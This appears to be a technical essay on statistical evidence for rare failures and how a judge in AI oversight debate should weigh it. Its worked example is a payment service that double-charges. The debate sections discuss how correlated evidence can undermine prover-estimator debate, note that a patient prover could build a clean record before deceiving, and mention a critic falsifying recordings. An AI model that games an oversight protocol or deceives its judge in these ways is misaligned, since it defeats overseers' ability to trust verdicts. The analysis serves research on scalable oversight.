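Theorem 1 gives the exact condition for reading a pass as general reliability: whenever a failure mode exists, the auditor's choices must eventually settle on subgroups where the system scores below q. For such an auditor, the two nulls become exact opposites as m grows to infinity, so passing the audit means that no failure mode exists. This is a good reason to search thoroughly, but a real audit has a finite budget, and the theorem doesn't show how large m must be.

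### What the audits found

The first experiment used GPQA, a set of 448 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Zhou and colleagues simulated a model's right and wrong answers so that they knew where the failures were. Accuracy was at or above the 85% threshold in biology and physics. In chemistry, it ranged from 25–40% in the worst version to 92–96% in a version with no failure mode. They set m at 40, allowed up to 250 observations and repeated each simulation 100 times.

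An auditor given the failure's location needed only about 15 to 25 observations to prove the failure existed. The adaptive auditors had to learn the location from the question text, but they still detected failures much more often than auditors that fixed their sampling plans in advance. The fixed-plan auditors often passed systems that had a failure mode. Those passes were statistically correct, because the auditor's null hypothesis concerns only whether this search will succeed, but a reader could easily mistake them for evidence that the system was reliable. When the system had no failure mode, the better auditors needed more observations to pass it. Changing m to 10 or 70 made little difference to the comparison.

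In the second experiment, they audited a real system that extracts information about patients' social circumstances, such as housing and substance use, from clinical notes. Human experts had labelled 81 notes in 28 categories, giving 2,268 comparisons. The system agreed with the experts 88% of the time overall, above the 83% threshold, but it fell below the threshold in 11 categories and agreed only 58% of the time in the worst. In 40 repetitions of up to 400 observations each, the best adaptive method concentrated on the weak categories and detected the problem more often than every other method except one that started with a list of the weak categories.

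### From weak subgroups to a rare double charge

Readers should treat a debate in which the critic searches and finds nothing as cautiously as a passed audit. If the critic tried only ordinary orders on a fast bank connection, the proposer's win is weak evidence that the software works on slow connections. The judge should report what the critic searched and how many runs it made, so that readers can judge how thorough the search was.

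Zhou and colleagues also warn about auditors that write their own test cases instead of drawing them from real data. Such an auditor may find a genuine weakness in a subgroup but overstate how common that subgroup is. This risk always applies to the payment critic because it invents its orders, so the judge has to check the shop's records to see how often customers place such orders.

The small sample sizes don't carry over to rare failures. In both experiments, a failure mode had to cover at least 5% of inputs, and the system made mistakes on a large share of them. If the service double-charged 1 in 100 orders of every kind, it would be 99% accurate on every subgroup and easily meet either threshold. Even if it failed at the tolerable rate and every double charge fell within the same 5% of orders, it would be 98% accurate on those orders.

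The judge could raise q to 99.9% to match the shop's standard. If the critic then bets on an accuracy of 99% and always tests the same kind of order, its bet on the payment service is the same as the simplest test that Zhou and colleagues use. At the alleged failure rate, the critic usually needs hundreds of runs to win the bet, because 99 out of 100 runs still pass.

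## When runs are not independent or the environment causes the failure

The calculations so far assume that runs are independent, but the payment test could easily break that assumption. If the dummy bank is slow for only ten minutes a day, sixty runs then could include several double charges, while thousands of later runs include none.

### What links one run to another

| What the runs share | What could happen in the payment test | Whose evidence looks too strong |
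|---|---|---|
| A cache | The first run stores the bank's answer, and later runs read it without contacting the bank. | The proposer's, because the later passes test nothing new |
| Test order | An earlier test leaves a charge in the database, and the payment test counts it as a second charge. | The critic's, because every run in that order fails for the same reason |
| Machine load | On an idle machine, answers always arrive before the service repeats its request. On an overloaded one, they often arrive too late. | The proposer's on the idle machine, the critic's on the overloaded one |
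| A random seed | Every run repeats the same sequence of delays, so 1,000 runs are really one run. | The proposer's if that run passes, the critic's if it fails |
| An outside service | The bank's test server breaks down, and every run fails until it recovers. | The critic's, because one breakdown looks like many failures |

Some of these can also repeat a failure instead of hiding it, as a cache does when it stores a faulty record.

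Clustered failures can greatly increase the judge's error rates. Suppose the judge makes its 630 runs in seven sessions of 90, and double charges happen only in sessions when the bank is slow, where they affect a tenth of orders. If 1 session in 100 is slow, the average failure rate is the tolerable 1 in 1,000, but the chance of false credit rises from 2.6% to 6.8%. If 1 session in 10 is slow, the average is the alleged 1 in 100, but the chance of false dismissal rises from 4.9% to 48%, which is the chance that none of the seven sessions is slow. Sequential tests also lose their usual guarantee against false credit, because a bet that is fair on average is not fair during a slow session.

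### What flaky Python tests have in common

In *An Empirical Study of Flaky Tests in Python*, Gruber, Lukasczyk and colleagues (2021) show how common such links are. They ran 876,186 tests from 22,352 open-source projects 400 times each, half in a fixed order and half in random orders, and found that 7,571 (0.86%) were flaky.

Test order caused 59% of the flakiness. Most of the affected tests passed alone but failed after another test had changed something they shared. A smaller group failed alone because they needed another test to set something up first. Another 28% came from the infrastructure, such as a failed software installation or a full disk. In a sample of 100 tests from the remaining 13%, network problems caused 42 and randomness caused 37. Only six involved concurrency or waiting for something to finish. The critic alleges this kind of fault in the payment service, so the study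 is a poor guide to how common that fault is.

Gruber and colleagues noticed that infrastructure failures often affected every run on one machine for a short time, so they divided 200 runs into ten blocks of 20. Each block ran without interruption on one machine, and the blocks ran hours apart on different machines. They blamed the infrastructure if a test's results differed only between blocks, and the project's code if any single block contained both passes and failures. This rule is sensible but can be wrong in both directions. An outage that starts halfway through a block looks like a fault in the code, and a service that fails only in the evening looks like an infrastructure failure.

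After removing the infrastructure failures, they treated the remaining runs as independent and estimated how many it takes to expose a typical flaky test with 95% confidence. Tests that don't depend on order needed 170 runs in a fixed order, and tests that do needed 31 runs in random orders. Ten runs would expose at most 33% of the first group and 54% of the second. Needing 170 runs implies a failure rate of about 1 in 57, so 170 runs would be too few for the payment dispute. The judge would have an 82% chance of seeing a failure at the alleged rate and a 16% chance at the tolerable one.

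Once a test has failed, one more run is usually enough to show that it can also pass. Many teams go further and count the test as passed if any rerun passes, which Gruber and colleagues warn can mask real bugs. With three attempts per test, this rule would reject a service that double-charges 1 order in 100 about once in a million tests.

### How much 1,000 linked runs are worth

A standard correction estimates how many independent runs would provide the same information. Let m be the number of runs on each machine and ρ the correlation between two runs on the same machine, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always agree. Each run on a machine adds its own variance to the failure count, plus a share ρ of that variance for each of the other m − 1 runs. The total variance is therefore 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent runs, so n runs are worth about

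n / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ).

For 1,000 runs on ten machines with ρ = 0.1, that is 1,000 / (1 + 99 · 0.1), or about 92. Spreading the same runs over more machines helps a lot:

| Machines | Runs on each | Equivalent independent runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | about 10 |
| 10 | 100 | about 92 |
| 100 | 10 | about 526 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |

Adding runs on the same ten machines helps very little, since even a million would give no more information than 100 independent ones. If all 1,000 runs pass and the judge counts them as 92 independent runs, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1 in 31 instead of 1 in 334, so the proposer would not have ruled out the critic's figure.

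The correction is only an approximation, and it suits rare events poorly. It adjusts the variance of the failure count, but what matters for a rare failure is often the chance of seeing none at all, and the variance doesn't determine that. Consider two services that both fail 1 time in 100 on average with ρ = 0.1:

- The first never fails on most machines but fails on about 11% of orders on 9% of them. Its chance of passing 1,000 runs on ten machines is 38%.
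- The second fails on 0.9% of orders on almost every machine but fails on every order on 1 machine in 1,000. Its chance of passing the same 1,000 runs is about 1 in 8,500.

The correction gives 40% for both. The judge also can't estimate ρ from a clean record, because there are no failures to compare. It is safer to report the number of machines alongside the number of runs. If ten randomly chosen machines all pass, up to 26% of machines could still be faulty at the usual 95% confidence level.

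### When the disputed work is an AI agent

The work under dispute may itself be an AI agent whose behaviour changes from run to run. Rabanser and colleagues tested 14 models on 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks, running each task five times. Where they could, they used a temperature of zero, which minimises the randomness in how a model chooses its words. They attribute the remaining variation to causes such as rounding differences and how many other requests the server was handling. Runs made in the same busy hour could share those conditions, so a judge should spread its runs over the day.

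All 14 models, including the newest (from late 2025), had low outcome consistency. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The agents tended to choose similar actions in each run but in a different order. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an agent that sometimes charges a customer's card before checking the stock and sometimes afterwards. An interruption between the two steps would cause a problem in only some runs.

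The consistency formula gives a task the same low score whether the agent failed once or twice in five runs, so the score mostly measures how often all five agree. This limits its use for rare failures, because an agent that fails 1 time in 100 would appear perfectly consistent on 95% of tasks.

If an agent always fails on certain orders and always handles the rest correctly, running one order 100 times is no more informative than running it once, so the judge should use its runs to try more orders.

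### Finding out what caused the failure

Suppose 6 of the judge's 630 runs end in a double charge and the proposer blames the test setup. The judge can check this with *control runs*, which repeat the test under the same conditions on a version known not to have the alleged fault. A good control for the payment service is a small program that sends each request only once. If the dummy bank still charges a customer twice, the problem is in the bank or the test.

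The judge should alternate the two programs on the same machines so that a slow period affects both, then compare their failure rates. If the rates were equal, each failure would be equally likely to come from either program. The chance that all six came from the payment service would then be 1/2^6, or 1.6%, and with only three failures it would be 12.5%. So three failures, though enough to credit the critic under the 630-run rule, don't show by themselves that the service caused them. Five against none would be enough (3.1%), but a service that fails at the alleged rate produces five or more failures in 630 runs only about 75% of the time. The judge may need more runs, or it may learn more by inspecting each failure.

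If the judge uses last month's version of the service as the control and it fails as often as the version under test, both versions may contain the same fault.

Next, the judge can swap the machines to see whether the failures stay with the original machine or follow the service, which suggests where the fault is. If the service fails only on one machine and the control never fails there, something about that machine triggers a weakness in the service.

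To find the trigger, the judge should start from the conditions under which the service failed and change one at a time, such as the bank's delay, the load on the machine or the number of simultaneous orders. If double charges stop when the bank responds quickly, that supports the critic's explanation. Changing one condition at a time from normal conditions would miss a fault that needs both a slow bank and two simultaneous orders. Each change also needs enough runs to show an improvement, about 300 if the service was failing 1 time in 100.

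The order and duration of the runs can also provide clues. *Practical Flaky Test Prediction using Common Code Evolution and Test History Data* (Gruber, Heine and colleagues, 2023) uses the *flip rate*, which is how often the result changes from one run to the next. Ten failures scattered randomly among 1,000 runs would produce about 20 changes, while ten in a row would produce at most two. A judge that sees only two changes should suspect a shared cause.

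They also expected failures to be unusually fast when a remote server is unreachable and unusually slow when a test waits until it times out. However, their best model used only the flip rate and two measures of recent code changes, so duration may add little. Duration also wouldn't settle the payment dispute, because the critic's explanation also predicts that double charges happen when the bank is slow.

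### When "it is only the test environment" is a defence

Even if the environment triggered a failure, the service may still be at fault. The proposer has a good defence if the condition can't arise in real use, such as a full disk on the test machine, or if the test misreported a correct result, such as when a dummy bank records one request as two. It has no defence if customers will encounter the condition and the service is supposed to handle it. For example, real banks are sometimes slow, which is why the payment service repeats requests.

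Gruber and colleagues made a similar distinction in their 2021 study. When a tool failed to download software that a project needed, they blamed the infrastructure. When a project's own request to an online map service timed out, they counted it as the project's flakiness, although the network was the immediate cause in both cases. But a project isn't responsible for everything that happens after it makes a request. It may be right to return an error if a map service hasn't answered after ten seconds, but it shouldn't charge a customer twice because a bank is slow.

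Rabanser and colleagues treat timeouts and temporary outages as conditions that a reliable agent should handle. They made 20% of certain operations fail and compared each agent's accuracy with its normal accuracy. Most models did almost as well with the faults as without them. The injected faults covered only some of what can go wrong, but the result makes it hard for a proposer to argue that an agent shouldn't be expected to handle a timeout.

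A proposer's claim that the failure never happens on its own machine is weak evidence. Gruber and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 315 tests were flaky on an automated build system, but 100 local reruns reproduced the problem for only 44 of them.

The best time to object to the environment is before the fresh runs begin, when the judge checks whether the critic's conditions are realistic. A proposer that accepted a slow dummy bank shouldn't be able to object after losing that the bank was slow. It can still object to an accident, such as a full disk, but the judge should then discard every run from the affected period, including the passes. Discarding only the failures would let the proposer improve its record by finding excuses for them.

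Linked failures can also change how much harm the service does. At the tolerable rate, the shop expects about ten double charges a year. If they happen only during a bank outage that comes once every five years, the same average means about 50 in the outage year and none in the others. Even if the shop can handle ten refunds a year, it may not be able to handle 50 in an afternoon.

### A blind spot that more checks don't remove

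Extra runs reduce random error, but they can't correct a mistake that every run shares. The forum post *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction* applies this argument to a proposed form of oversight debate, and says that no specialist has checked its reasoning.

The post concerns prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) describe in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. One debater, the prover, divides a claim into smaller ones, and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. An honest prover is guaranteed to do well only if its argument is *stable*, meaning that small errors in those estimates have a limited effect on the conclusion. The 2025 version of the paper, which the post criticises, proves that majority voting can make an argument stable if each question has enough independent pieces of evidence.

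Suppose each piece of evidence is wrong 10% of the time. If the errors are independent, a majority of 5 pieces is wrong 0.9% of the time, and a majority of 21 is wrong about 1.4 times in a million. But if all the pieces rely on the same assumption, and are wrong only when it is false, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, however many pieces there are. Checking each piece separately wouldn't reveal the difference, because its error rate is 10% in both cases.

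That argument is correct, but the post is wrong to call this shared blind spot the worst case. A blind spot that makes a random 11 of the 21 pieces wrong could occur 19% of the time without raising any piece's error rate above 10%, and the vote would be wrong each time because 11 is a majority.

The post also corrects for correlated votes in the same way as for runs on one machine. With a correlation of 0.01, any number of votes counts as at most 100 independent ones. The correction again works poorly for rare events. A majority of 100 independent votes, each with a 10% chance of error, would almost never be wrong. But the post's own method, which uses the error rate and the correlation, gives a worst-case chance of about 0.6% that the majority is wrong.

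The debate paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues supports the post's main concern. It cautions that the independence condition "cannot be verified via calls to the oracles", so asking the judge more questions can't establish it, and it leaves open how to verify the condition in general. The post suggests estimating the correlation from past debates with the same prover, but notes that a patient prover could first build up a clean record.

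But the theorem assumes that each piece of evidence is very likely right whatever the other pieces turn out to be. This rules out a shared blind spot, so, as the post acknowledges, the blind spot doesn't disprove the theorem. Independent evidence is also only one way to make an argument stable. If an argument is unstable, the main guarantee still protects the judge from a dishonest prover, though the judge sometimes rejects an honest one. That protection is weaker if the judge has replaced its original questions with majority votes, because a shared error could change the answer itself, a risk Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out.

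The paper's July 2026 revision corrects an error in the main theorem by changing the definition of stability. The new definition limits the effect of errors in the estimates, even if those errors are correlated. In the paper's example, two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. The chance that errors overturn this majority is at most four times the chance of an error in any one study. This limit is much weaker than independent evidence would give, but it holds however the errors are related, including when the studies share a blind spot.

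The payment test could also miss every double charge, because its dummy bank might be unable to record a second charge. Suppose the judge gives this a 10% chance and thinks it equally likely that the service never double-charges or does so 1 time in 100. After 300 clean runs, the probability that the service is faulty is 12.6%. More clean runs can't bring it below 9.1%, because a faulty service would pass every run if the bank couldn't record second charges. The judge can remove this doubt by deliberately charging one order twice and seeing whether the test fails. If it does, the probability after the same 300 clean runs is 4.7%.

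## Getting stronger evidence from fewer runs

The methods so far all wait for the failure to happen by chance. The judge can learn more from each run by controlling what normally varies, such as how long the bank takes to answer. But controlled runs differ from ordinary ones, so the judge can't read the ordinary failure rate directly from their results.

### Replaying a recorded failure

A computer that starts in the same state and receives the same inputs almost always does the same thing, so an intermittent failure must come from something that differs between runs. For the payment service, that could be the random seed, the order details, the bank's responses and their timing, or the order in which the service's *threads* (parts of a program that run side by side) execute. If the critic records all of these during a failing run, the judge can reproduce the failure in one run.

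*Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability* (O'Callahan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) describes rr, a free tool that does this for ordinary Linux programs. It records everything the program receives from the operating system and the exact moments when one thread took over from another, then reproduces both during replay. It runs only one thread at a time, to stop threads from interfering with each other in ways it can't record. Recording less than doubled the running time of programs that do little in parallel, but highly parallel programs slow down a lot.

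The recordings can also be very large. *Lightweight Record-and-Replay for Intermittent Tests Failures* (2019) therefore proposes recording only the messages between threads and the order in which threads run. These recordings are smaller, but the failure may not reappear if it depended on something that wasn't recorded.

When a failure is very rare, recording it is worthwhile even if the recording takes a lot of resources. *Causality analysis*, a page by Antithesis, which sells software testing, describes a bug that made the database etcd return out-of-date data about once per 11,000 hours of processor time. A judge repeating the search would need about 33,000 hours for a 95% chance of seeing the bug again, but Antithesis runs programs in a simulation that can replay any failure exactly.

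The simulation may also help find such bugs. *Jesse's Notes from the Antithesis BugBash Conference* reports that one bug at MongoDB had appeared once in many years of stress testing, and that Antithesis found it reliably in about 24 hours. These accounts come from the seller and a customer, so they may not be typical.

### What a replay proves about the double charge

Suppose the critic's recording shows that the service requested a payment, got no answer for six seconds, and sent the request again under a new order number. The bank then confirmed both payments. The judge replays the run and sees the new order number, which refutes the proposer's argument that the bank would refuse the second request because it has the same number as the first.

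During a replay, the recording supplies the bank's answers, so the replay doesn't show that a real bank would charge twice. The two confirmations prove only that the recording contains two confirmations. To test for a double charge, the judge should run the service with a live dummy bank, delay its answer by six seconds and count the charges.

If that run also ends in a double charge, the judge knows that the failure is possible under these conditions, but not how often it happens. The judge could replay the recording 630 times and see 630 failures, but they would count as one run. The replay also doesn't show whether the conditions are realistic. The shop's records might show that the bank often takes six seconds to answer, or that it has never taken that long.

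The critic could also have edited the recording. O'Callahan and colleagues assume that the program won't try to sabotage rr, which is reasonable for developers debugging their own code but not for two opponents in a debate. Haeberlen (2010) considers a case closer to a debate, in which Alice wants evidence that Bob's machine is faulty. Alice and Bob don't trust each other and may not understand the software, and the evidence has to convince a third party. *Accountable Virtual Machines*, by Haeberlen, Aditya and colleagues, proposes machines that keep records nobody can later disown, so that an auditor can check what the software did. In the payment debate, the judge's own machine could make the recording, or the dummy bank could sign and date each answer.

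A recording is less useful once the proposer has changed the code, because the new version may send different requests from those recorded. A short plan that sets the order of only a few events may work better. *REINS* (2026), a tool for finding bugs that depend on thread order, can replay a recorded run exactly, or try to make a few named events happen in a given order and leave the rest to chance. The judge could ask for a run in which the bank completes the first payment before the service sends the second request. If the new version still charges twice, the fix has failed. If the events never happen in that order, the fix may have worked, or the plan may no longer fit the code.

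Without such a plan, the judge has to wait for the failure to happen again. In an example from Antithesis, a bug appears once in 195 hours of processor time. If that were its true rate, there would be a 13% chance that it wouldn't appear in another 400 hours. The chance rises to 33% after allowing for the uncertainty in estimating the rate from a single occurrence.

### Choosing the thread order at random

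If nobody has caught the failure yet, the judge can search for it more efficiently than by repeating the test. *A Randomized Scheduler with Probabilistic Guarantees of Finding Bugs* (Burckhardt, Kothari and colleagues, 2010) introduced *probabilistic concurrency testing* (PCT), a method that controls which thread runs next.

Suppose the payment service has two threads. The answer thread receives the bank's confirmation and marks the order as paid. The retry thread checks whether the order is paid and, if not, sends a second request. Suppose also that the bank refuses a second request until the answer thread has acknowledged the first payment. A double charge then requires this sequence:

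1. The retry thread finds that the order is unpaid.
2. The answer thread acknowledges the payment and marks the order as paid.
3. The retry thread sends the second request anyway.

In this sequence, the check must come before the acknowledgement, and the acknowledgement before the second request. Burckhardt and colleagues define a bug's *depth*, d, as the smallest number of ordering constraints that is enough to trigger it, so this bug has a depth of 2.

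Tossing a coin before every step to decide which thread runs next would be a bad way to find some bugs. If one thread has to take 20 steps before the other takes its first, the coin has to land the same way 20 times in a row, which happens about once in a million attempts. PCT makes far fewer random choices:

- It gives each thread a random priority.
- It always runs the highest-priority thread that isn't waiting for something.
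- At d − 1 randomly chosen steps, it moves the running thread to the bottom of the order.

The payment bug requires one such change. PCT finds the bug if the retry thread starts with the higher priority and loses it immediately after checking the order. The answer thread then marks the order as paid, and when it finishes, the retry thread resumes and sends the second request.

For a program with at most n threads and k steps, Burckhardt and colleagues prove that each run finds a bug of depth d with probability at least

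1 / (n · k^(d − 1)).

With 2 threads, 100 steps and a depth of 2, the chance is at least 1 / (2 · 100), or 1 in 200. The 2 comes from the starting priorities and the 100 from the timing of the change.

### A bounded claim that the fault is absent

This guarantee is most valuable to the proposer, because it doesn't depend on how rare the failure is in ordinary use. If the service has a bug of depth 2, the chance that N independent PCT runs all miss it is at most

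(1 − 1/200)^N,

which falls below 5% at 598 runs. At ten seconds per run, that takes about 1 hour and 40 minutes. After 598 ordinary clean runs, the proposer could rule out only failure rates above 1 in 200. After 598 clean PCT runs, it can claim with the same confidence that this test has no double charge of depth 2, even one that would appear only once in a billion ordinary runs.

The claim has to include its limits, which are one test input, a maximum number of threads and steps, and one bug depth. Five clean PCT runs at depth 1 are enough to rule out bugs of that depth, because each run has at least a 1 in 2 chance of finding one. At depth 3, that guaranteed chance falls to 1 in 20,000, and the number of clean runs needed rises to 59,914, which takes about a week on one machine.

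Burckhardt and colleagues suggest that many bugs of this kind have a small depth. All the bugs in their experiments had a depth of 1 or 2, but this supports the claim less than it seems to, because deeper bugs are harder to find.

The scheduler also has to control whatever causes the failure. If the dummy bank runs on another machine, PCT can't delay its answers. Making the bank a third thread would solve this, but the guarantee would fall to at most 1 in 300. PCT also runs only one thread at a time, as rr does, so neither tool can reveal bugs that depend on threads seeing each other's changes in different orders, which modern processors sometimes allow.

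Burckhardt and colleagues compared PCT with *stress testing*, which means running a program repeatedly under heavy load. Each method ran the programs a million times:

| Program | Stress testing found the bug | PCT found the bug | PCT's guaranteed minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barnes, a scientific benchmark | 0.74% of runs | 49.2% | 50% |
| Pbzip2, a file compressor | never | 70.1% | about 0.01% |
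| A work-stealing queue, which shares tasks between threads | never | 0.2% | about 0.03% |
| Dryad, a system for distributed computing | never | 16.4% | about 0.002% |

PCT usually did much better than its guarantee because a bug can often occur at several points in a program. It fell slightly short on Barnes because the software sometimes adjusts priorities to keep one thread from blocking the others forever. A judge relying on the guarantee should therefore allow a small margin.

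The measured rates are better, but the proposer can't use them to reduce the number of runs, because nobody can measure how often PCT would find an unknown bug. PCT found the known bug in the work-stealing queue about once in 500 runs, but the proposer would need about 8,900 clean runs to claim that the queue has no other bug of depth 2.

PCT is one of several such methods. *Concurrency Testing in the Linux Kernel via eBPF* (2025) reports that randomised schedulers tend to outperform systematic searches on large programs, and that companies including Amazon and Microsoft have used controlled schedulers of this kind.

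### Running the risky orders more often

*Importance sampling* can use fewer runs to estimate how many customers will pay twice, which neither a replay nor PCT measures. The judge tests failure-prone orderings more often than they occur in real use, then gives each failure less weight to correct for this.

Let P(z) be the share of real orders that are of type z, and Q(z) the share of test runs that use this type. Let f(z) be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it passes. After N runs with orders drawn according to Q, the estimated failure rate is

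(1/N) · Σ f(zᵢ) · P(zᵢ) / Q(zᵢ).

If the judge tests a type of order ten times as often as it really occurs, each failure of that type counts as a tenth of a failure. The estimate is right on average as long as Q(z) is above zero for every type of order that can fail.

As before, suppose the bank is slow on 1 order in 50, and double charges affect 1 in 20 of these orders and no others. The overall failure rate is then exactly the tolerable 1 in 1,000. If the judge uses a slow bank for half of 1,000 test runs, the expected results are:

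| Bank | Share of real orders | Share of test runs | Weight of each failure | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 2% | 50% | 0.04 | 25 |
| Fast | 98% | 50% | 1.96 | 0 |

The estimate is 25 · 0.04 / 1,000, or 1 in 1,000. Its typical error is about 20% of the true rate. The judge would need about 25,600 ordinary runs to match that precision.

The judge can't enter these 25 failures into the 630-run rule, which assumes ordinary orders. But if it is satisfied that fast orders never fail, it can test only slow orders and convert the two overall rates to rates for slow orders. An overall rate of 1 in 1,000 means that 1 in 20 slow orders fails, and an overall rate of 1 in 100 means that half of slow orders fail. Eleven runs are enough to distinguish these rates. If the judge credits the critic when at least three runs fail, alpha is 1.5% and beta is 3.3%.

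That is far fewer than 630 runs, but it depends on two assumptions that the 11 runs don't test: the bank is slow on 1 order in 50, and fast orders never fail.

### How badly chosen weights mislead

If the critic persuades the judge that the bank is slow on 1 order in 50 when the true figure is 1 in 500, every weight on a slow order will be ten times too large, and so will the estimated failure rate. More test runs can't correct this, because the mistake is in P, the description of real orders. The judge should take P from the shop's records, not from either debater.

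The choice of Q can be just as misleading. Suppose fast orders fail too, 1 time in 200, which makes the true failure rate about 1 in 170. If the judge tests only slow orders, it will still estimate 1 in 1,000, no matter how many runs it makes.

Testing only a few fast orders hardly helps. If fast orders make up 1% of test runs, each failure on one has a weight of 98. In 1,000 runs, there is a 95% chance that no fast order fails, and the estimate stays near 1 in 1,000. Otherwise, usually just one fails, which raises the estimate to about 1 in 10. The estimate is right on average but almost always far from the truth. Worse, when no fast order fails, the confidence interval will be misleadingly narrow.

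The standard protection is to draw a fixed share of the test runs from real orders, in their real proportions. If that share is a tenth, no weight can exceed 10, and if it is half, no weight can exceed 2. The judge should also have its own machine draw the orders, then check that each type appears about as often as it should under Q.

### Rare mistakes in three language models

*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) applies importance sampling to AI systems that almost never fail. (This is a different group from the one that studied Qiskit Terra.) "Five nines" means 99.999% accuracy, or one failure in 100,000. Measuring that failure rate with a typical error of a tenth of its size takes about 10 million ordinary runs.

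The study tested three fairly small models: Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, gpt-oss-20b with low reasoning effort, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The tasks came from nine templates for school maths problems, each with about 100,000 versions that used different names and numbers. A model answered each version several times and failed if its most common answer was wrong or if there was a tie.

Many of the failures had a pattern. On one template, 86% of Qwen's failures involved recipes with exactly one cup of water, which it needlessly converted into 16 teaspoons. On another, 82% of gpt-oss's failures came when 2/7 of some golf balls were blue. It calculated 2/7 of 84 as 12 instead of 24. On a third, 81% of Gemini's failures came when one of the numbers was 35. For example, it multiplied 35 by 43 incorrectly.

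Kim and colleagues used the *cross-entropy method* to find a good Q without knowing these patterns. It starts by choosing every value equally often, then makes values that appear in failures more likely in the next round. After ten rounds, they mixed the result with the original distribution to limit the weights.

The largest saving was for Gemini on the template with the number 35, where evenly distributed sampling needed 156.22 times as many problems to get a 99% confidence interval of the same width. That result used 16 answers per problem, and with four answers the saving on the same template almost disappeared. Across all other templates and models, the largest saving was a factor of about 17, and in some cases there was none. The method works best when failures are concentrated on a few inputs, and taking the most common of many answers helps by removing scattered mistakes.

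A judge would also find it harder to trust the confidence intervals. Kim and colleagues repeated each estimate 100 times and reported only settings for which 98% to 100% of the intervals contained the true rate, which they could calculate very precisely from many stored answers to every problem. They also reported the savings from the best sample sizes they tried. A judge doesn't know the true rate, so it can't check the intervals or choose the best sample sizes this way. It also has to estimate P, which Kim and colleagues knew exactly because they had created the problems.

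Still, the results give a critic good reason to look for a pattern before asking the judge to make thousands of runs. They also show that an ordinary accuracy score can hide differences in failure rates. On one template, all three models were more than 99.9% accurate, but Qwen failed on 0.061% of problems and gpt-oss on 0.025%.

The method helps a proposer much less when the service is sound, because it can't locate failures until some have occurred. When a model made no mistakes on a template, Kim and colleagues used the ordinary calculation for a series with no failures. Even with a million problems, that calculation could only show that the failure rate was below about 5 in a million.

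## How debate theory settles a disputed probability

Nearly all the rules so far come from statistics and software testing. Debate research has one protocol of its own for a disputed probability, from Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate, the work behind the "centriphylation" example. "Doubly efficient" means that neither an honest debater nor the judge needs an impractical amount of computation. The paper proves that a judge can settle a long argument full of uncertain steps by sampling only one of them. The proof assumes that small errors don't matter much, but they can matter a great deal for a rare failure.

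### Sampling one disputed step

The debate is about a plan with many steps. Some steps consult an *oracle*, a source of yes-or-no answers whose workings nobody can inspect. In the paper, the oracle is mainly human judgement. It is *stochastic*, so the same question can get different answers, each with a fixed probability. The payment service is also a stochastic oracle, where each run is a question and "yes" means a double charge.

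The paper's example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. One step excludes any study with a clear methodological flaw. People may disagree about whether a study has one, so the proposer has to give a probability. The debate takes the steps in order:

1. The proposer states the probability that the oracle would answer yes at this step.
2. The debaters draw an answer with that probability. Each contributes a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's, and they add the two and drop any whole part. The result is evenly spread if at least one debater chose honestly, so neither can steer it.
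3. The critic accepts the step or stops the debate.

If the critic stops the debate, the judge ignores the rest of the plan and asks the oracle that one question many times. The proposer loses if the share of yes answers is too far from the probability it stated. Otherwise it wins, so a critic that stops at an accurate step will almost always lose. If the critic never stops, the last step's answer is the verdict.

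Suppose the proposer excludes a study and says that three quarters of people would find a clear flaw in it. If the critic ends the debate at that claim, the judge asks human raters whether the study has a clear flaw and compares the share who say yes with three quarters.

### What the guarantee promises

The theorem applies to plans that give the right answer at least two thirds of the time when someone follows them faithfully. It makes two promises:

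- *Completeness 3/5*: if the right answer is yes, an honest proposer wins with probability at least 3/5, whatever the critic does.
- *Soundness 2/5*: if the right answer is no, an honest critic keeps the proposer's chance of winning to at most 2/5, whatever the proposer does.

Both hold even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power, and they are only slightly worse than what the plan itself achieves. In the appendix, the 2/5 is the sum of the plan's own error of 1/3, 1/150 for small inaccuracies in the stated probabilities, and 3/50 for unlucky samples.

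A judge that is wrong 40% of the time isn't much use in a single debate, but it can repeat the debate and take the majority verdict. About 65 debates bring the error rate down to 5%.

### How far a small error can travel

The allowance of 1/150 depends on the plan's *Lipschitz constant*, K. If every probability in the oracle changes by at most δ, the probability that the plan ends in "yes" changes by less than K · δ.

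A plan to place one order and check whether it was double-charged has a K of about 1. A plan to place 10,000 orders and check whether *any* was double-charged has a K of about 10,000. When failures are very rare, raising the failure rate by 1 in a million raises the second plan's chance of a "yes" by almost 1 in 100.

K determines how precisely the judge has to check the disputed step:

- d = 150K, rounded up;
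- the judge takes r = 192 · d² · log 100 samples;
- the proposer loses if the judge's estimate differs from the stated probability by 1/(4d) or more.

The logarithm must be natural. The proof in the appendix requires that the judge's sample mislead the judge at most 1 time in 50, and its bound on that chance is 2 · e^(−log 100), which equals 1/50 only with natural logarithms. For K = 1, d is 150, the tolerance is 1 in 600, and r is about 19.9 million. That is nearly 20 million ratings of one study in the caffeine review, or more than six years of runs on one machine for the payment service.

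These constants were chosen for the proof and aren't a recommendation. The appendix uses a loose bound on sampling error, and a standard tighter one (Hoeffding's inequality) gives the same guarantee with a sixth of the samples. If the proposer states a probability of zero, the judge needs far fewer still, because the proof then only requires it to tell a failure rate of 1 in 1,200 from 1 in 400 while being wrong at most 1 time in 50 in either case. The judge can do this with about 9,600 runs by ruling for the critic if 15 or more fail, and a sequential test would usually stop sooner. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a version of the proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The Lean version has different constants, which they advise readers to trust if unsure.

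The tolerance is a bigger problem for rare failures than the number of samples. Suppose the proposer says double charges never happen, the true rate is 1 in 10,000, and the critic stops the debate. In 19.9 million runs, the judge would see about 2,000 double charges and still rule for the proposer, because 1 in 10,000 is well within the tolerance of 1 in 600. At the shop's tolerable rate of 1 in 1,000, the judge would see almost 20,000 and give the same verdict.

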